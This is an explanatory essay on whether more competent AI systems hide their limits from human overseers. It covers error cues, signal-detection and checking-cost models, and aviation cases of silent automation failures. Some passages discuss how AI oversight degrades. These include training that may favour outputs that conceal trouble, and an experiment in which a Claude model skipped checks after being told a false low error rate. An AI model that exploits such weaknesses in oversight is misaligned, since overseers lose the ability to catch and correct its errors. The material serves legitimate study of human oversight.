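# Does greater AI competence hide the limits of what a system can do from the people overseeing it?

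## The cues people use to anticipate a machine's errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of artificial intelligence as deliberate work by people who monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce risk. It applies the idea to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Few overseers have time to check everything, so they look where they expect trouble, based on the machine's past mistakes, how hard the task seems, and visible signs that something is wrong. The worry is that a more competent machine gives them fewer of these cues.

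Two hypothetical document translation programs fail in different ways. The weaker one handles French and German but turns a contract in a rare language into gibberish. Even a reader who doesn't know the original language can see the failure, so an office that uses the program soon learns to send those contracts to a human translator. The stronger one produces fluent English from every language, and the translation is nearly always right. But occasionally it reverses a clause, so that the landlord's duty to repair the roof becomes the tenant's, and a reader can't detect the error from the English text alone.

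Each program has a competence boundary, which separates the tasks or conditions it handles correctly from those where it fails. The weak translator works in some languages and fails in others, so a reader can find its boundary in an afternoon. The strong translator handles far more, but it still mistranslates parts of ordinary contracts, where nobody would think to look for errors. Its reversed clause is a silent failure, an error with no visible sign that anything is wrong.

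Observability, which is separate from skill, is how well a system's feedback lets people see what it is doing, what it will do next and how close it is to its limits. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named observability and the user's power to redirect the machine as the two properties that designers must build in from the beginning. If the strong translator underlined every clause that it could read in two ways, it would make just as many errors but be much easier to oversee. In a machine with several operating states, such as an autopilot, good feedback also helps people know which state the system is in and how it will behave there, which is called mode awareness.

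### Five error cues

An error cue is anything an overseer can perceive that helps them predict where or when a system will be wrong. Five kinds matter for the evidence on this question.

The most obvious cue is how often errors occur. Someone who reads twenty documents from a translator that gets one in five wrong will see about four errors and learn what they look like. If the translator gets one in a hundred wrong, the same reader has roughly an 82% chance of seeing none. This cue necessarily weakens as a system improves and makes fewer errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on the people who run automated industrial plants, that operators will not monitor a control system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

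Overseers also expect a machine to fail first on the tasks that they would find hard themselves, and the weak translator does fail in this way. Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a system fails more often on tasks that people find harder. Where it is low, reading the difficult contracts closely and approving the easy ones with little checking seems sensible but puts the effort in the wrong place.

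Readers also give a great deal of weight, perhaps too much, to surface errors such as garbled words, broken grammar or a missing table column. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people a series of machine translations, each followed by a human translation of the same passage. The researchers expected a fluent translation with the wrong meaning to reduce trust in the system more than a clumsy one that was closer to the original, but the clumsy one reduced it more. Each group saw only one bad translation, so the particular text may explain some of the difference. The finding mattered because neural translation systems were then replacing older ones. The neural systems wrote more fluently, but sometimes produced fluent text that had nothing to do with the source.

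A larger experiment came closer to the invented example. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations. Visitors judged each translation and then chose which of two pictures the message described. In one message, the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation said "write" instead of "stepped on", so it suggested a picture of a wall of sticky notes rather than the correct picture of a floor. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy translations but not the ones that changed the meaning, while those with good Spanish noticed both. Visitors with no Spanish noticed neither, even though native English speakers had spotted the clumsy ones when the researchers tested their materials. The groups with no Spanish (63 people) and good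 Spanish (36) were small. Still, the result fits a distinction Gaube and colleagues draw between three requirements: a cue has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and the overseer has to read it correctly. A study that shows only that a cue exists establishes only the first.

A system's behaviour can also warn people, as when it hesitates, asks a question, reports low confidence or refuses. Designers can add such signals on purpose, which makes this cue the natural place to look for a remedy. The signals help only if they track real errors. Stated confidence needs to be calibrated, meaning that it matches actual accuracy, and the system needs to abstain (decline to answer, or report that a task cannot be done) on the tasks it would have got wrong.

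The fifth cue is gradual decline before failure, which warns overseers only if they can see it. A worn pump delivers a little less each week, and an attentive operator sees the breakdown coming. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" this decline. If a controller opens a valve a little wider each time the pump weakens, the flow reading stays steady until the valve can open no further, and by then the trend is beyond control. Engineers often list graceful degradation, which means getting worse slowly instead of stopping suddenly, as an advantage of people over machines. Bainbridge thought it a bad aim for computers because it makes failure harder to monitor, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

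Cues can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with competence. When paper mills moved their operators from the plant floor into control rooms, as Lee and Seppelt recount in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many had relied on. The control-room instruments did not necessarily replace that information. Something similar seems to hold for AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, found that what users can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how an organisation deploys it as well as on the model.

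Whether a failure counts as silent also depends on who is checking for it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) traces failures in a working agent system that ran 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks. All of these passed during most of the incidents, and a person looking at the product as a user would found more of the failures than any other method. However, the collection consists of failures that the tests had missed, so the tests were bound to look bad. Lee and Seppelt see a general trade-off in which more complex automation is often more capable but less understandable. But anyone who finds fewer cues around a better system still has to show that the improvement removed them, rather than a change in the screen or the job.

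### Three claims, and why they come apart

The worry conflates three claims. The first is that the cues fade as systems improve. The second is that the miss rate, the share of a system's errors that the overseer fails to catch, then rises. The third is that more errors get past the overseer in total, or that total harm rises.

None of these guarantees the next. An office that can no longer spot bad translations by eye might start paying a second translator to check every contract, so its miss rate would stay the same even though the cues had faded. The miss rate can also rise while every cue stays in place, because the overseer is bored.

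The step from the miss rate to escaped errors is a matter of multiplication. Escaped errors are the errors that get past the overseer, and their number equals the number of errors times the miss rate. Here are some invented figures for the two translators, with two versions of the strong one:

| Translator | Errors per 1,000 documents | Miss rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 200 | 5% | 10 |
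| Strong, 10 errors | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Strong, 30 errors | 30 | 60% | 18 |

In both strong versions, the overseer is twelve times as likely to miss any given error. With 10 errors per 1,000 documents, the office is still better off, because errors have fallen by a factor of twenty. With 30, it is worse off, because they have fallen by a factor of less than seven. The first two claims can therefore be true while the third is false, and a study that reports only a miss rate cannot show whether the third is true.

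A miss rate also cannot go above 100%, so a translator that makes fewer than 10 errors per 1,000 documents lets through fewer than the weak one did, even if nobody checks its output. The risk that a better system lets more errors through is therefore greatest where overseers used to catch most of them. An overseer who missed half of the old system's errors can at worst miss twice as large a share of the new system's, so fewer errors will escape if the new system makes less than half as many.

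Harm also depends on how much people use the system and how much damage each missed error does. The office may trust the strong translator with a hundred times as many documents, or with leases instead of menus. Each error that looks right may also do more damage, since people act on it. In the museum experiment, the only errors that made visitors significantly worse at choosing the picture were those that changed the meaning in a way that was relevant to the choice.

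In its published safety assessment, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best aligned model so far and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because clients will follow a good guide onto harder ground. The comparison gives a reason to expect higher stakes, but that reason would hold even if overseers still caught the same share of errors.

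### From industrial plants to AI agents

Most discussions of this worry begin with Bainbridge's paper. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) places it in the period after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, when managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators to eliminate human error. Bainbridge replied that designers who try to do this leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate and to watch the rest.

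In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge considered it nearly impossible for a person to monitor an automated plant effectively. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but the operator must then notice when the alarm fails. Checking the computer's decisions is no easier. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem broadly acceptable. Meanwhile, the operator's own skill decays from lack of use. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

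This argument says that automation can give people worse evidence, because the controller masks the trend or the decision is too fast to follow, and that it can make people worse at monitoring, through boredom and lost practice. Either mechanism would raise the miss rate, but only the first concerns cues. An experiment that finds more missed errors does not by itself show which mechanism is responsible. Bainbridge also did not count accidents before and after automation. Her case bears on the first two claims but does not settle the third.

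The current statement of the worry, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026), leans towards the second mechanism. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents face more plans, tool calls and reasoning than they can read, and so many requests for permission that they learn to approve them without looking. With long use, Mitchell and colleagues argue, supervisors also lose the critical habits and expert knowledge they would need to object. They also cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

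They also propose a mechanism that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Signs of trouble would then become harder to see even if the systems became no more competent. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, not a measured effect.

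Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that better explanations and logs will not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, users seldom study them closely, and no interface cures fatigue. In their view, people who expect better-aligned systems to make oversight unnecessary are assuming advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. The first two replies seem reasonable. But this is a position paper, and some of its evidence on lost attention comes from users' own accounts. Its replies also concern the quality of oversight, so a critic could accept them and still argue that an agent that is rarely wrong does less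 damage with a poor overseer than one that is often wrong does with a good overseer.

The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act are based on the assumption that overseers can learn a system's limits. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and to detect anomalies. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, citing late technical standards as one reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

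## What mathematical models of monitoring predict as errors become rare

The lawmakers who wrote Article 14 assumed that overseers can learn where a system fails. The time this takes depends on how often the system fails, and the amount of checking worth doing depends on the consequences of a missed error. Three simple models quantify these relationships and predict that even an overseer who is never bored or careless will miss more errors.

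### Learning from errors

Suppose the translation office checks n documents and finds nothing wrong. If every document has the same chance p of containing an error, independently of the others, a clean run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small p,

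p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean documents are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and it takes 3,000 to bring the bound down to 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply this "rule of three", which they took from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley, before assuming that a technique with no recorded complications is safe.

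The bound covers only how often a system fails. To learn where it fails, the office needs to see actual errors, and at an error rate of p it needs 10/p checks on average to see ten of them. That is 100 checks at a 10% error rate and 10,000 at 0.1%. An office that checks 50 documents a week would need two weeks at the higher rate and nearly four years at the lower one, and by then it would probably be using a different program. The office has to wait even longer if it needs to see many kinds of error. If a translator makes five equally common kinds of mistake, the office has to see about eleven errors on average before it has seen every kind.

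The office has to see the same number of errors from either translator, though, so rarer errors make learning slower without requiring more mistakes. A better system may also fail in fewer ways, leaving less to learn.

The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker recognises only a share s of errors, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so someone who spots half the errors needs twice as many clean documents to reach the same bound. Someone who reads only the English text can't see a reversed clause, so s is zero for that kind of error, and no number of clean readings is evidence of how often it occurs.

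Overseers can also use evidence beyond their own experience, so slow learning is a problem mainly for those who don't. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining a clean record with whatever else is known, and warns that using the 95% bound out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Overseers can also pool their findings. A hundred offices that each check 100 documents could together complete the 10,000 checks in two weeks.

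*The Institutional Window* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the overseer's skill. In its model, people gain skill by working through cases that the machine gets wrong, and lose skill on cases that they leave to the machine. To avoid a net loss, they must work through at least a share h of all cases:

h = γ / (φp + γ)

where φ is the rate of learning and γ the rate of loss. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50% at a 10% error rate and 91% at 1%. For radiologists, the paper puts it at more than nine cases in ten, which would leave little of the labour saving. The required share rises with reliability as long as checking a correct output teaches less than diagnosing a failure. This is the lost practice that Bainbridge described, and it would happen even if every error cue stayed in place.

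### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Signal detection theory describes how an observer should decide between two possibilities from uncertain evidence. Gaube and colleagues apply it to monitoring an AI system. Each output looks suspicious to the overseer to some degree, x. Wrong outputs have a higher x on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The sensitivity d′ ("d prime") is the difference between the average x of wrong and correct outputs, measured in standard deviations, and it falls as the signs of error become fainter.

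Let M be the cost of missing an error and F the cost of a false alarm, which means rejecting an output that was right. Before looking, the odds that an output is wrong are p/(1 − p). Looking multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio L(x), which is how many times more probable the impression x is for a wrong output than for a right one. Calling the output wrong pays when the odds times M exceed F, and rearranging gives the rule:

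L(x) > ((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)

The standard version of the theory, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes it, assumes two bell curves with the same spread. With right outputs centred on 0 and wrong ones on d′, the rule becomes a threshold on x itself:

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)]

The miss rate is the area under the wrong-output curve to the left of c. If d′ is 2, a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 10% of outputs are wrong, then c = 1 + ½ ln 9, or about 2.1. This is just above the mean of the wrong-output curve, which is 2, so the overseer misses 54% of errors. The table gives results for other cases.

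| Error rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | d′ | Miss rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 16% | 79 | 79 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 54% | 54 | 16 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 90% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 523 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 16% | 1.6 | 158 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 31% | 3.1 | 309 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 3.9 | 405 |

In the first three rows, the miss rate climbs from 16% to 90%, although the cues stay the same and the overseer makes the best possible use of them. This happens because a suspicious-looking translation is less likely to be wrong when errors are rare. One that looks exactly as suspicious as the average wrong translation has a 45% chance of being wrong if the error rate is 10%, but only a 7% chance if it is 1%, so letting it through is usually correct. Escaped errors still fall from 54 per 1,000 to 9, because there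 are far fewer errors to catch.

Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally harmful is odd for contracts, where a reversed clause may do far more damage than an unnecessary second reading. If a miss is as harmful as 100 false alarms, the overseer flags much more and catches nearly everything at a 10% error rate. But when the error rate then drops to 1%, escaped errors rise slightly, from 1.4 to 1.6 per 1,000 translations. The office is still better off, because it now rejects 158 good translations instead of 523. Total harm, measured in false alarms, falls by about half, from 660 to 316. However, only about one flag in twenty is correct at the lower error rate, and automatic warnings have the same problem.

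Fading cues matter most when a miss costs much more than a false alarm. With equal costs and a 1% error rate, the overseer already misses nine errors in ten, so lowering d′ can add at most one escaped error per 1,000. At the higher miss cost, halving d′ to 1 doubles the escaped errors to 3.1 per 1,000, more than twice as many as escaped with the old translator at a 10% error rate. The total cost is then 614, which removes most of the benefit of the better translator. If d′ falls to 0.5, the total cost reaches about 800, and the office would have done better to keep the old translator.

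These predictions assume that the overseer knows the error rate. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes people as estimating three things, not necessarily consciously, and *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* lists what they have to judge: how common the targets are, how bad each outcome is, and how closely targets resemble the rest. A mistake about any of these puts the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose the true error rate is 1% and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, but the overseer believes the rate is 0.1%. They will miss 56% of errors instead of 16%, so 5.6 errors per 1,000 checks will escape instead of 1.6. Overseers could easily make this mistake, because it takes about 3,000 clean checks to support the belief that the rate is as low as 0.1%. They could also adjust too little as errors become rarer,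 and would then catch more errors and raise more false alarms than they would with the formula's threshold. Experiments on rare targets can show which mistake people actually make.

### Deciding how much to check

The detection model does not account for the operator's other tasks. An operator has several things to watch, and looking at one means not looking at the others. *Attention and Complacency* (2000), by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, bases its argument on this limit. A machine that seldom fails deserves few looks, so even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures while looking elsewhere. If the best schedule is one look an hour and a fault shows for ten minutes, the ideal operator catches one fault in six. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than an ideal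 monitor would have. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency", writing that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency now generally require monitoring below some normative rate, yet researchers have often counted a missed or slowly detected failure as complacency in itself. The ideal rate is also hard to determine. The usual starting point is John Senders's research on how people watch dials, which found that they look more often at signals that change faster, in a linear relationship (*On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*). That gives no obvious answer for a machine that works steadily and then fails. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*,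 Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) worked out an optimum for a flight simulation task, and it was the same however reliable the automation was. People who used highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimum, but they improved with time, which Bagheri and Jamieson thought inconsistent with complacency.

Other assumptions make the ideal amount of checking depend heavily on reliability. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats the checking of an AI draft as a search in which an error takes k minutes to find on average, and each further minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error is p × e^(−V/k). Finding the error saves C − R minutes, where C is the time lost downstream if it escapes and R is the time needed to repair it now. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long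 as the chance of an undiscovered error is above

p* = k/(C − R)

so the best checking time is k × ln(p/p*), or zero if p is already below p*. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and C is 600, which puts p* at about 0.85%. His formulas then give these results:

| Error rate | Checking time per draft | Miss rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 | Expected checking, repair and damage per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
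| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.1% | none | 100% | 1 | 0.6 minutes |

The same number of errors escape in the first two rows because a sensible checker stops at the same remaining risk whatever the system's error rate was. The whole benefit of the better system is saved time. Fewer errors escape only when the error rate drops below p* and checking stops altogether.

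This exact result depends on how the search works. If the checker stops at the first error found, Lijo calculates, slightly more errors escape as the system improves, and with other detection curves the escape rate changes gradually. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses a simpler rule for someone deciding whether to verify an AI's answer or trust it: verify if the chance of an error exceeds the effort of checking divided by the damage from an escaped error. If a complete check takes 10 minutes and always finds the error, and an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, the cut-off is 1.7%. At a 2% error rate the overseer checks everything and no errors escape, while at 1.5% they check nothing and 15 errors per 1,000 answers get through. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds that such abrupt changes are a general feature of work in which people delegate to AI and checking takes effort.

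Lijo tested some of these predictions on a Claude model that checked drafted financial briefs for planted errors. Its instructions gave prices for checking and for escaped errors that made a full check worthwhile above a 4.5% error rate. When told truthfully that 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 10% and above, it always checked everything. When told 3% while the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. The experiment shows that a checker that bases its effort on prices and a stated error rate can miss many errors if that rate is false. It used one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

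### When rare checking stops being rational

Like the detection model, the formula has the weakness that the checker must know p. In Lijo's example, an overseer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft and lets ten times as many errors through, provided the true rate is high enough that they still do some checking. Once the damage is included, they lose 33.5 minutes. An overseer who makes the opposite mistake loses only 7 minutes, so it is better to check too much when in doubt. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p*, the overseer needs 352 fully checked, clean drafts. After only 35 such drafts, the true rate could still plausibly be almost ten times as high.

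Average error rates are also misleading when errors cluster. Suppose 100,000 documents contain 100 errors, 90 of them in one batch of 180 produced after a faulty software update. A full check takes 5 minutes, and each error that escapes wastes 600. An overseer who relied on the average error rate of 0.1% would check nothing and lose 60,000 minutes to errors. Checking every twentieth document takes 25,000 minutes but reveals the bad batch after about 40 of its documents, early enough to catch roughly 70 errors that would have wasted 42,000 minutes. Light, regular sampling therefore saves more time than it takes, even though checking a typical document does not.

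A system's track record, even if accurate, can become useless when conditions change. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour of the Driver?* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a driver whose adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, has always worked. The driver then meets traffic that looks familiar but differs slightly, and wrongly expects the system to handle it. Emergency braking systems, by contrast, activate so seldom that drivers get few chances to learn how they behave. Inagaki doubts that drivers would relax because of them, since a system that acts for a few seconds frees no time for anything else. An overseer who has stopped checking is in a worse position than either driver, because silent failures can increase without any visible sign.

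Under the formula, almost everything is worth checking if a single error would be catastrophic. If an escaped error costs 100,000 times as much as a check, skipping the check makes sense only when the error rate is below about 1 in 100,000, and showing that the rate is that low would take some 300,000 checks with no errors found. Average cost is also a poor guide when an organisation wouldn't survive the first bad outcome.

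An overseer may rationally check less than the employer would want, because the overseer spends the time checking while someone else often bears the damage from missed errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting people to keep checking grows without limit as the AI improves. For example, catching 90% of errors raises accuracy from 90% to 99% when the AI is wrong one time in ten, but only from 99.9% to 99.99% when it is wrong one time in a thousand. The second gain is a hundredth of the first, so the employer has to pay a hundred times as much per point of accuracy to reward the same effort. An employer could avoid this by paying for something other than accuracy, such as finding planted errors.

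### Consequences for the three claims

Only the learning model directly addresses whether cues fade, and it covers only one cue, past errors. The visibility of errors is an input to the other two models, so they don't show whether a better system's remaining errors are harder to see.

The case for a rising miss rate is stronger, and it holds even if errors don't become harder to see. In both the detection and checking models, the best possible overseer misses a larger share of errors as they become rare. A higher miss rate with a more reliable system could therefore reflect a sensible decision to look less, hidden errors, or lapses of attention. To distinguish these causes, a study would have to measure how visible the errors are and how much people check, and compare that checking with the optimal amount.

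Whether total harm falls as errors become rare depends on the stakes and on what else changes. If the overseer's beliefs are accurate and errors stay equally visible, the examples show escaped errors falling sharply when a miss does little harm and staying roughly level when it does serious harm, although escaped errors can jump if the overseer checks either everything or nothing. Under these conditions, the combined loss from errors and checking is lower at a 1% error rate than at a 10% rate in every comparison. That loss can rise if the remaining errors are much harder to see or if overseers trust the system far more than its reliability warrants. Heavier use can also outweigh a lower error rate. If an organisation triples its volume of AI output while the error rate halves, and its overseers miss the same share of errors as before, the number of escaped errors rises by half. The overseers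 may well miss a larger share, since, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, even motivated supervisors have limited capacity.

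## Accident reports and pilot studies of automation that fails silently

Aviation offers decades of evidence on what overseers can see, which is only an assumption in the detection and checking models. Psychologists and accident investigators closely followed the automation of airliner cockpits from the 1980s. In many of their cases, unlike that of the strong translator's reversed clause, the machine did what its designers intended but the crew had expected something else.

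### What pilots knew about their flight computers

A flight management system is the computer that flies an airliner along a route the pilots have entered. In one mode it climbs at a rate the pilot has set, and in another it follows a programmed profile of heights and speeds. According to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers, quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), a typical airliner had about 25 modes for thrust, vertical and sideways control, and their rules sometimes made the flight path hard to anticipate. For this reason, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted predicting the next mode as part of mode awareness, so a pilot who can only name the current mode lacks it.

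Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire about automation surprises to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Problems with entering data accounted for 54 reports, largely because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. Another 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation, where pilots couldn't picture the path the computer had calculated, and 28 involved mode changes that nobody had commanded.

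In one case, controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path.

Pilots who had been surprised by the automation were probably more likely to answer, so these counts show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often. For a better test, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots each fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, while an instructor and an observer asked questions and introduced faults. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training.

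Just before take-off, the 20 pilots had to say how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autthrottle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must also disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it couldn't explain why it was necessary. Later the observer switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indication disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

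The same pilots were good at routine work. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the standard tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Experienced pilots did much better than the newcomers on only three tasks, which did not include the abandoned take-off. This fits the learning model, since few pilots ever abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The pilots also did not necessarily know what they lacked. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

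The study has limits. The pilots described the abandoned take-off but did not perform it, and Sarter and Woods built the flight around known trouble spots. The study had no comparison group in a simpler cockpit, so it can't show that more automation made pilots' knowledge worse. Pilots' understanding also varies with the situation. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events, and the share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86%.

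### How one action comes to have two results

A mode change is indirect when the pilot didn't ask for it. The system may switch modes when the aircraft reaches a target height, or to protect the aircraft. If a pilot sets too steep a climb, for example, the 737's computer abandons the chosen climb rate to keep the speed safe. The hardest changes to foresee happen when an ordinary input has an extra effect in certain conditions.

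In Sarter and Woods's account of the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft happened to be within 200 feet of the previous target. Within that band, the selection also put the aircraft into open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the computer holds the speed by lowering the nose. The aircraft sank steeply towards the ground short of the runway. The crew realised what had happened about 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. The cockpit displayed the mode, but Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot had no reason to expect a change and so didn't look.

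A much simpler machine can surprise its user in the same way. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a car's cruise control. Asaf Degani was driving in slow traffic on a wet night and set the cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 mph for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. He then took an exit that ran downhill and up again to a busy junction, and lifted his foot to let the car slow down. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control resumed and drove the car into the junction, which happened to be empty at the time.

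Degani's method is to draw a diagram of every state the machine can be in and every event that moves it from one state to another. The analyst then compares this with what the controls and displays show. For the cruise control, the states are:

| State | How the car gets there | What happens with no foot on the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver switches it off | Car slows |
| 2. On, not engaged | Driver switches it on | Car slows |
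| 3. On, speed stored | Driver brakes | Car slows |
| 4. Engaged, driver overriding | Driver accelerates past the set speed | Car slows to 40 mph, then holds it |
| 5. Active | Driver sets a speed or presses "resume" | Car holds 40 mph |

The analyst looks for two states that appear identical to the user but respond differently to the same action, as states 2 and 4 do. The switches have the same settings in both, and the car had no light showing that cruise control was engaged. Andre and Degani deliberately assume that the driver remembers nothing, since a good display should make memory unnecessary. Under that assumption, more training would not help, because even a driver who understands the system perfectly can't tell what will happen without something like an indicator light.

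The method can find such traps before anyone builds the machine. It can't determine whether people will notice a difference that the display does show, which was the problem at Bangalore. It also needs a design with a manageable list of states, which the strong translator lacks.

### Autopilots that conceal a growing problem

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that poor feedback caused the accidents that critics blamed on too much automation. Accident rates had fallen as cockpits became more automated. In his view, automation of middling intelligence made the feedback problem worse, because it could take over the work in normal conditions but could not handle every emergency or keep people informed.

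One of his cases came from a captain's report to a confidential NASA scheme. At 35,000 feet, the second officer of a three-engine airliner noticed that fuel was falling in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines. The captain sent him to look at the wing and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. A leak had put the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating by gradually turning the wheel. Any of the three could have seen the wheel move, but the movement was a weak cue. In an informal rerun in a NASA simulator, the crew member playing the second officer missed it again, even though he had read the report.

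Norman imagines the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the plane pulled harder to one side, the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. The autopilot made the same corrections without reporting them. He suggests that designers leave out such feedback because the equipment works without it.

The comparison may overstate how reliably human colleagues speak up. Norman's example of silence without automation is a 1979 crash on Cape Cod, in which a captain flew too low and didn't answer the first officer's calls. The captain may already have been dead from a heart attack, but he so rarely answered calls that his silence gave no warning. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. These cases support Norman's claim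 that automation isn't the only source of silence.

His best-known case is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in 1985. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the official US investigation, show the autopilot turning the wheel left to hold up the right wing:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
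|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For the first 73 seconds, the bank changed by only about a degree while the autopilot used up the rest of its range. Bainbridge had described two years earlier how automation can camouflage a failure in this way. The aircraft then rolled over and fell more than 31,000 feet before the captain regained control. Only two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

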